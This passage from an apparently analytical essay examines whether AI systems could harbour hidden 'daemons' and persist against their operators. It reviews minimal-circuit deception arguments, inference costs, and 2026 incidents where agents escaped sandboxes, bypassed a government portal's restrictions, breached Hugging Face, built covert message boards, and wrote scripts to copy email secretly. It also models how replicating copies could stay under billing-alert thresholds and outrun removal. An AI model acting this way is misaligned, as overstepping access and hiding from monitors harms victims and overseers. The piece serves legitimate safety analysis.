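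With a trillion kinds of order, planning has the advantage instead. Preparing every response would take 10¹⁸ operations, nearly all of them for orders that never arrive, while planning for the million that do arrive still takes 10¹². But a selection process that penalises only running time doesn't count the operations used in preparation. It will still favour stored rules, provided that training has enough computing power to prepare them and the program has room to store them.

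Ordinary neural-network training doesn't penalize running time in this way. A typical network performs the same number of operations on every pass, whatever it uses them for, so planning that fits into one pass adds no running time. The fixed number of operations does limit how much planning a pass can include, though the chess network Leela fits some look-ahead into 15 layers. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a system can raise this limit by saving intermediate results and returning to them. Reasoning models do so by writing out their steps, and since each step costs money, their developers do have a reason to penalize length.

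### Whether the smallest circuit can hide a daemon

A strict enough penalty on computation might remove daemons altogether. In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates. Each gate works once per answer, so the number of gates measures the computation.

Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon, meaning a subprogram with its own goal. A daemon that predicts the weather with 1,000 gates might use 900 of them to make the prediction and 100 to work out whether predicting well serves its goal. Replacing those 100 gates with a fixed "yes" leaves a smaller circuit that predicts equally well and can never decide to stop.

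Nobody has proved this intuition. Christiano acknowledges that "daemon" has no exact definition, and a daemon's parts may be so tangled, or even deliberately encrypted, that no efficient procedure could separate the 900 gates from the 100. The claim also can't apply to problems that themselves require planning. For example, a circuit that predicts a chess player's moves may have to contain something that plays chess.

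Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive under a certain condition. Suppose the task is to label pictures according to whatever examples come with them. A circuit can't store answers for every possible set of examples, so the smallest one may contain a learning procedure that trains a model on the examples and then runs it. Limiting the number of gates keeps the whole circuit small, but it doesn't make the learning procedure choose the smallest model. Hubinger shows that if the procedure yields a deceptive model on even one task in some set, the set can be merged into a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

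A reader noticed that the proof uses nothing about deception and would work for any other property. It shows that a bad result on one task in a set carries over to the merged task, but it assumes that such a result exists. Another reader doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know the right rules of thumb, whereas the smallest circuit would already contain them. Hubinger replied that it is hard to imagine stored answers beating a general method at, for example, finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The reader agreed about stored answers but still expected good rules of thumb to do better.

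The objection seems strongest for narrow tasks and Hubinger's reply strongest for broad ones, much as in the toy model of search and tuning. We can't infer much directly about present systems from either argument. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because nearly all realistic training also favours simple programs, and simplicity can favour a short, powerful planner. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation time might be part of a safeguard but can't be enough on its own.

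Outside the theory, a program that behaves well only during training still has one disadvantage in speed, because it has to check whether training is over and a program that always behaves well does not. But if an answer takes 10¹² operations and the check takes a million, the check adds only one part in a million to the running time, which ordinary variation would hide.

### Whether an efficient system would remove its daemons

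Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* looks at the same problem from the position of a system that contains the daemon. An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune and can ask a simulated adviser for the design. In the formal version, a design works only if a scrambling function turns it into a binary number that begins with 100 zeros, so the agent would need about 10³⁰ blind trials to find one. The adviser knows two such designs, one harmless and one that also serves the adviser's purposes, and offers the second. The agent can check that the design works, and accepts it because it cares most about having a working rocket.

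Taylor found this a strange position for an ideal agent. By simulating the adviser, the agent has carried out every step of the adviser's reasoning, so it should be able to use what the adviser knows and pick the harmless design. A commenter replied that extracting this knowledge might take an unreasonable amount of time. Christiano met the same obstacle with tangled circuits.

Taylor soon accepted that the argument probably doesn't hold in general. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* argues instead that efficient agents will have daemons and will use part of their resources to suppress them. Taylor compares this to cancer in whales. A tumour that took over a whale would fail to gather food, and would need defences against tumours of its own. A daemon that displaced an efficient system would likewise have to use resources on defence, so needing them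 doesn't put the original system at a disadvantage.

Defending against daemons could take a lot of computing time. Taylor pictures an agent as a hierarchy in which each level sets goals for the level below, and a goal can go wrong at any level. If protection adds 10% to the running time at each level, five levels add 61% and ten add 159%. One reader suggested that systems might instead tolerate daemons as a normal part of operating. Another doubted that well-built minds develop sophisticated daemons, since the brain's visual system never seems to try to take over.

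Taylor's argument makes it plausible that a very efficient system would keep daemons in check if they used a lot of computing power. The argument doesn't extend to daemons that use little, because an efficient system wouldn't use 10% of its computing power to recover 1%. Whales have defences because, over many generations, those with weaker defences died sooner. A newly trained system has no such history unless its developers supply one. Its defences may also miss threats that its goals don't cover. For example, Taylor describes a system whose goals concern only an idealised computer, so it ignores a daemon that exploits a physical fault in the memory chips.

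### What one running copy costs

Even if finding a planner took no computation, running it would require enough memory to hold its parameters. That memory equals the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. Using fewer bits per parameter saves memory but loses some accuracy.

| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
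| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

The last row is for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a capable open-weight model from December 2024. At 8 bits per parameter, it fits on a server with eight accelerators (chips built for this kind of calculation) with 141 GB of memory each. Rents vary widely, but at an illustrative $3 an hour per accelerator, the server costs $24 an hour, $576 a day or about $210,000 a year.

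Further copies on the same server cost much less, because they can share one set of parameters and each needs only its own working memory for the text it is handling. If that takes 7 GB, the spare 457 GB has room for 65 copies, at about 37 cents an hour each, although they will run more slowly when all are busy. Moving a copy to a different machine means paying for a whole server again.

The cost of a decision depends on how much the model writes before it acts. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), a plan of 10,000 tokens costs two cents and a quick answer of 100 tokens costs a fiftieth of a cent. A service that sorts a billion emails would pay $20 million to plan for each one or $200,000 for quick answers, so it will nearly always use quick answers. For a software repair that would take an engineer an afternoon, even a thousand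 plans would cost only $20. Running costs therefore tend to keep models that plan at length out of cheap, repetitive work, but do little to keep them out of work where a good decision is worth more than a few dollars.

No customer pays to run an unwanted copy. At the rents above, a copy of the large model on its own server would have to earn $576 a day, or use computing that somebody else pays for and may notice on a bill. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits would fit on a single gaming card with 24 GB of memory, which is far easier to get than a server, but it would generally plan less well than the large model.

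## Where monitoring would stop such an agent and where it might persist

Whether a program can keep running against its operators' wishes (premise 5) depends largely on its host environment. Some environments run out of a resource before a program can spread far. Others have plenty of resources, but somebody watches them and has the right to switch the program off.

| Host environment | What runs out | Who would notice | Who may switch it off |
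|---|---|---|---|
| Closed simulator | Simulated memory | The experimenter | The experimenter |
| One machine with quotas | Memory and processor time | The owner | The owner |
| Rented cloud servers | Money, or the account's quota of machines | Whoever pays the bill, and the provider | The account holder or the provider |
| A developer's own cluster | Free chips | Engineers and security staff | The developer |
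| Many machines with different owners | Very little, until few suitable machines are left | Each owner, or nobody | Each owner, but only on their own machine |

### Simulators and single machines

The soup of random programs, in which replicators often took over, had room for 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs. A replicator that copied itself once in every round would need at least 17 rounds to fill the soup. It could not spread further, because the programming language has no instruction that reaches outside the simulated memory. This limit holds even if nobody notices the takeover, and the experimenter can end the takeover by closing the simulator.

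Practical work often requires connecting the simulator to something outside, so it is no longer closed. OpenAI runs many of its training and evaluation tasks in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company gave some sandboxes no internet access but let the models inside install software from an internal package service. In May 2026, agents reached the internet through that service.

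On a single machine, the operating system can limit how much memory each user's programs take and how many of them run at once. A program that keeps starting copies of itself soon reaches those limits. If the owner never set any, the program may freeze the machine, which the owner will notice. Language models run short of memory even sooner. A gaming card that holds one model of 30 billion parameters has no room for a second set of parameters.

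A quota limits the number of copies but doesn't stop the original program from running. A program that stays within its quota could run for years on a machine that nobody inspects, like the forgotten process on the office server. The owner can still stop it by cutting the machine's power, however capable the program is, provided that no copy has left the machine.

### How fast copies could spread on rented servers

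Cloud servers remove the limit of a single machine but add a bill. Suppose an unwanted program starts as one copy on a rented server, the number of copies doubles every six hours, and each copy needs its own server at $20 an hour. After *t* hours, counting only completed doublings, the number of copies is

N = 2^(t/6).

If somebody discovers the program after three days, it will have doubled 12 times, to 4,096 copies. Together they cost about $82,000 an hour.

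Cloud providers usually limit the number of machines that one account can rent. A quota of 64 machines would end growth after six doublings, or 36 hours. Money could run out at about the same time. The first six hours cost $120, and each six-hour period after that costs twice as much as the one before, so the total after *k* doublings is $120 × (2^k − 1). An account with $10,000 of credit would have spent $7,560 after 36 hours. The 64 copies then cost $1,280 an hour, so the remaining $2,440 would last just under two hours.

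| Limit | Assumed size | When it takes effect | Copies at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account quota | 64 machines | 36 hours | 64 |
| Credit | $10,000 | 38 hours | 64 |
| Discovery | 3 days | 72 hours | 4,096, if nothing else stops growth |

The quota takes effect first in this example, but it leaves 64 copies running. The credit limit stops all of them if the provider switches off servers that nobody is paying for. Discovery would come first only if the account had plenty of credit and its quota were above 4,096 machines.

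Doubling the quota gives the program only six more hours of growth. Detecting the program six hours sooner halves the number of copies. An operator who discovered the program after 36 hours would find 64 copies even without a quota. With no quota and unlimited credit, the total bill after three days would be $491,400, about half of it from the last six hours.

The operator also has to find nearly all the copies. If a sweep removes 99% of the 4,096, about 41 remain, and at the same rate they will grow back to 4,096 in about 40 hours. An operator who sweeps once a day must remove 15 of every 16 copies to keep the number steady, because the survivors multiply 16-fold before the next sweep.

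A doubling time of six hours is fast for a large model, because each copy must obtain another suitable server and a way to pay for it, and most programs can do neither.

### Why bills catch greedy programs more easily

Suppose the program runs on the account of a company that normally spends $3 million a month on cloud computing, or about $4,167 an hour. Its staff investigate any hour in which spending is more than 5%, or $208, above normal. After 18 hours the program has eight copies, which cost $160 an hour, so the extra spending is still below the threshold. After 24 hours it has 16 copies, which cost $320 an hour, and the staff investigate.

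A program that stayed at ten copies would cost the company $200 an hour, or $144,000 a month, and never prompt an investigation. Accounting therefore limits how large an unwanted program can grow, but it may not reveal a small one. The limit is higher for companies that spend more, since ordinary variation in a large bill can hide more copies. A small business with one server would notice an extra $20 an hour almost at once.

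The company could lower its threshold to 0.4%, or about $17 an hour, which would catch even a single copy. But if ordinary spending varies by a few per cent from hour to hour, the staff would receive false alarms nearly all day and might stop checking them.

Staying small also limits the program. Ten copies can do far less than 4,096, and a copy that saves money by planning less will cope worse with obstacles. But if a copy cost $2 an hour instead of $20, a hundred copies could run below the company's threshold.

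Monitoring also acts as a selection process, and selecting against detected behaviour can favour undetected behaviour.

### Two worms that had no goals

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves across a network, show how differently greedy and frugal replicators can fare. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first on 2 November 1988. It did nothing except spread, and by a common estimate it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

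The Morris worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven the new copy stayed anyway. Copies therefore piled up on the same machines until little processor time was left for anything else. Processor time was the first resource to run out, and administrators, who could switch the machines off, noticed the slowdown within hours. Some disconnected their machines from the network, and within about a day programmers at several universities were circulating fixes.

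Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted much longer. It spread to millions of Windows computers through a fault that Microsoft had fixed the month before, because many owners hadn't installed the fix. It clogged some office networks, but the owner of an infected home computer might notice nothing. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group, which cut most copies off from their authors' instructions. But the group had no general right to clean other people's computers, and Microsoft still counted the worm on 1.7 million machines in the last quarter of 2011.

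Neither worm was agent-like. Conficker changed over time, but its developers wrote the changes. So a program can persist against the wishes of millions of computer owners without planning anything.

A worm can spread much more easily than a language model because it is so much smaller. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a one-megabyte worm takes less than a tenth of a second to copy. A 671-gigabyte model takes about 15 hours, and hardly any of the computers that Conficker infected could have run it. A 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes, so size is much less of an obstacle for small models.

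### Inside a developer's own cluster

Large models run most easily on the clusters of the companies that develop them. A developer has complete authority over its own cluster, but an unwanted program is harder to notice there because heavy computing is normal and no outside provider sends an invoice that would reveal it. The most detailed public record of agents misusing such a cluster comes from the events at OpenAI in 2026.

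OpenAI's staff had at least two early chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the package service offline only after the agents' heavy use crashed it on 4 July, nearly six weeks after they first reached the internet on 26 May.

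This makes the detection lag hard to define. OpenAI's staff saw some of the behaviour almost immediately, but the people in charge of the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The crash, a resource-use problem, prompted a stronger response than the earlier alert about suspicious behaviour.

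Rebuilding the service deleted the agents' message board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had created a new board and regained access to the internet. Most of them used an experimental model trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model. Deleting the messages therefore did not remove the learned behaviour, which was stored in the model's parameters. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

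Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses language models to sort real warnings from daily noise in its security data, and that this system flagged the intrusion. AI tools then helped its staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company used an open-weight model on its own servers because the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack commands.

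Hugging Face closed the faults, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents had broken in. It could keep the agents out of its own systems but couldn't switch them off, because they were running at OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials because the attackers had used them.

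The shutdown took several more days. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. The company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

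On balance, this record supports the sceptic's claim that a developer can stop its agents, but not the claim that it would do so quickly. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents once they understood what was happening, because the company owned the machines. But by then the agents had been attacking systems in two companies for over a week. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It had left those safeguards off so that the evaluations would show the models' full abilities.

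The access a program gains may remain after the program stops. On 19 July, agents using a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. No single agent had to keep running for this to happen. A search only for running copies would miss such material.

### On other people's machines

In several other cases in 2026, agents entered the computers of organisations unconnected with the agents' developers. The table shows the approximate time from the first known access to its discovery. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it shows the time to public disclosure instead.

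| Organisation entered | First known access | Discovery or disclosure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it on 11 August | 54 days |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | April | Anthropic disclosed it in July | Up to about 3 months |
| WorkOS, a US technology company | 25 October | An employee noticed on 30 October | 5 days |

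In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent bypassed the restrictions and read non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the Australian government said the agent did not access any individual's medical data.

OpenAI found the access during a review of its models' behaviour and told the agency 30 days later, 84 days after the access occurred. The company wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and the agency took another five days to inform the national cybersecurity authority. The government's own systems hadn't detected anything, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that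 an investigation would examine why.

Less is public about the Anthropic breaches. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes them to a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, that gave Claude models internet access between April and July. It also lists a similar case from May, when a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. These accounts give the date of the first mistake but not when each victim could have noticed it, so the three-month lag is only an upper estimate.

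In a more recent case, a security researcher was testing an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in software when the tool left its test environment and entered WorkOS's systems. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that an employee discovered the problem by noticing unusually high system use, but by then the tool had finished copying customer data in bulk. The researcher later came forward and said that he had deleted the data.

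Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop trying. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's website on 20 October. Epoch noticed, and set up a test address and a channel for the agents to write to its staff. The test address received 36,411 requests in three hours, more than three a second. A site's owner can hardly miss that much traffic, but an agent that read one file a day might look like an ordinary visitor.

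The table gives lags only for discovered cases, and some undiscovered ones may have lasted longer. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs a security company, warns that a firm without good monitoring may never notice what its own agents do. He thinks the risk is much greater when someone leaves an agent alone with a long, difficult task than when a person exchanges messages with it.

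At the growth rate in the earlier example, even the shortest lag in the table would allow 20 doublings, or about a million copies. Nine days would allow 36 doublings, or 69 billion copies, far more than the world's computers could hold. With lags this long, a fast-growing program would run out of machines or money before anyone discovered it, so quotas and payment checks matter more than investigations for stopping rapid growth. Investigations matter more for a program that grows slowly or stays the same size.

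OpenAI describes its agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation tasks, and nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were trying to stay alive. An agent working on a task may still need access for days at a time, so it can cause its operator some of the same problems as an agent that tries to preserve itself. But it has less reason to continue once somebody withdraws the task.

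People disagree about whether to call this a loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI lost control of much of its computing infrastructure. The same article cites a United Nations scientific panel that defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in July and didn't know for several days that it needed to stop them. But it could stop them once it knew, and premise 5 requires programs that continue even after people know they need to stop them.

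OpenAI disclosed a milder case on 18 November. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address, but it never ran them. OpenAI said it wasn't certain what caused the behaviour.

### Whether current models could replicate

The 2026 incidents involved agents that entered other systems, which is easier than setting up working copies of themselves there and keeping them running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills needed to do this. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

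AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. Its results for the best models date from the third quarter of 2025, so they may understate what newer models can do. The tests cover the parts of replication separately and, where possible, use imitations of services such as cloud providers and payment companies. AISI explains that a model that can't do the parts probably can't replicate, but being able to do them all doesn't guarantee that it can.

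Other researchers have tested the whole sequence. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models from eight families, each given tools for operating a computer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told agents to break into a particular server and install a working copy of their own model there. They counted a copy as working only if it answered requests. The largest open-weight model had 122 billion parameters, so a copy at 16 bits per parameter would take up 244 gigabytes.

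These experiments test whether a model can replicate, since the researchers chose the goal and the target. They don't show that a model would try to without being instructed, or that it could pay for its copies afterwards. But they do show that at least one existing model can carry out the steps in sequence, so we can't rely on models being unable to.

A model could also reproduce in ways that resemble evolution more closely. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had small language models copy their parameters with mutations, write instructions for training offspring, or teach offspring from their own output. Selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches. It also lowered their mutation rates. Unlike any organism, a language model can lower its own rate to zero, and its copies would then stop evolving. Hintze found that replicating a large model by teaching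 its offspring is infeasible for now, for technical and economic reasons.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is less reassuring about the longer term. In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, it found no decisive barrier to a large population of copies that no person controls. It has since studied whether AI systems could start unauthorised copies inside the companies that develop them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses that work, suggests that models might start such copies to get more computing power, because training rewards them for solving problems by whatever means they can find and more computing helps with hard problems. METR had also found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A model could have this motive without having a goal of surviving, though it would still need the ability and the opportunity to start copies.

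Whether a population of copies lasts depends on both how well the program replicates and how quickly owners find and remove the copies. Suppose replication takes five steps and a program succeeds at each step 60% of the time, so about 8% of attempts succeed. A program that makes two attempts a day will produce a new copy about once every 6.4 days. If owners remove each copy after five days, each leaves 0.78 successors on average, and the population dies out. If they take nine days, each leaves 1.4 successors on average, and the population grows.

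The program's skill makes a large difference. If it succeeds at each of the five steps 80% of the time, it completes all five in about 33% of attempts. The population then grows unless owners remove each copy within about a day and a half. Even the fastest discovery in the table, at WorkOS, took five days.

The calculation assumes that owners find each copy separately. On a developer's cluster or a single cloud platform, one discovery can lead staff to all the other copies, because the company can search every machine and has the authority to switch it off. Many separate owners would have to quickly share what they found, and each would have to clean their own machines. Many of Conficker's victims still hadn't cleaned theirs three years later, although the fix was free.
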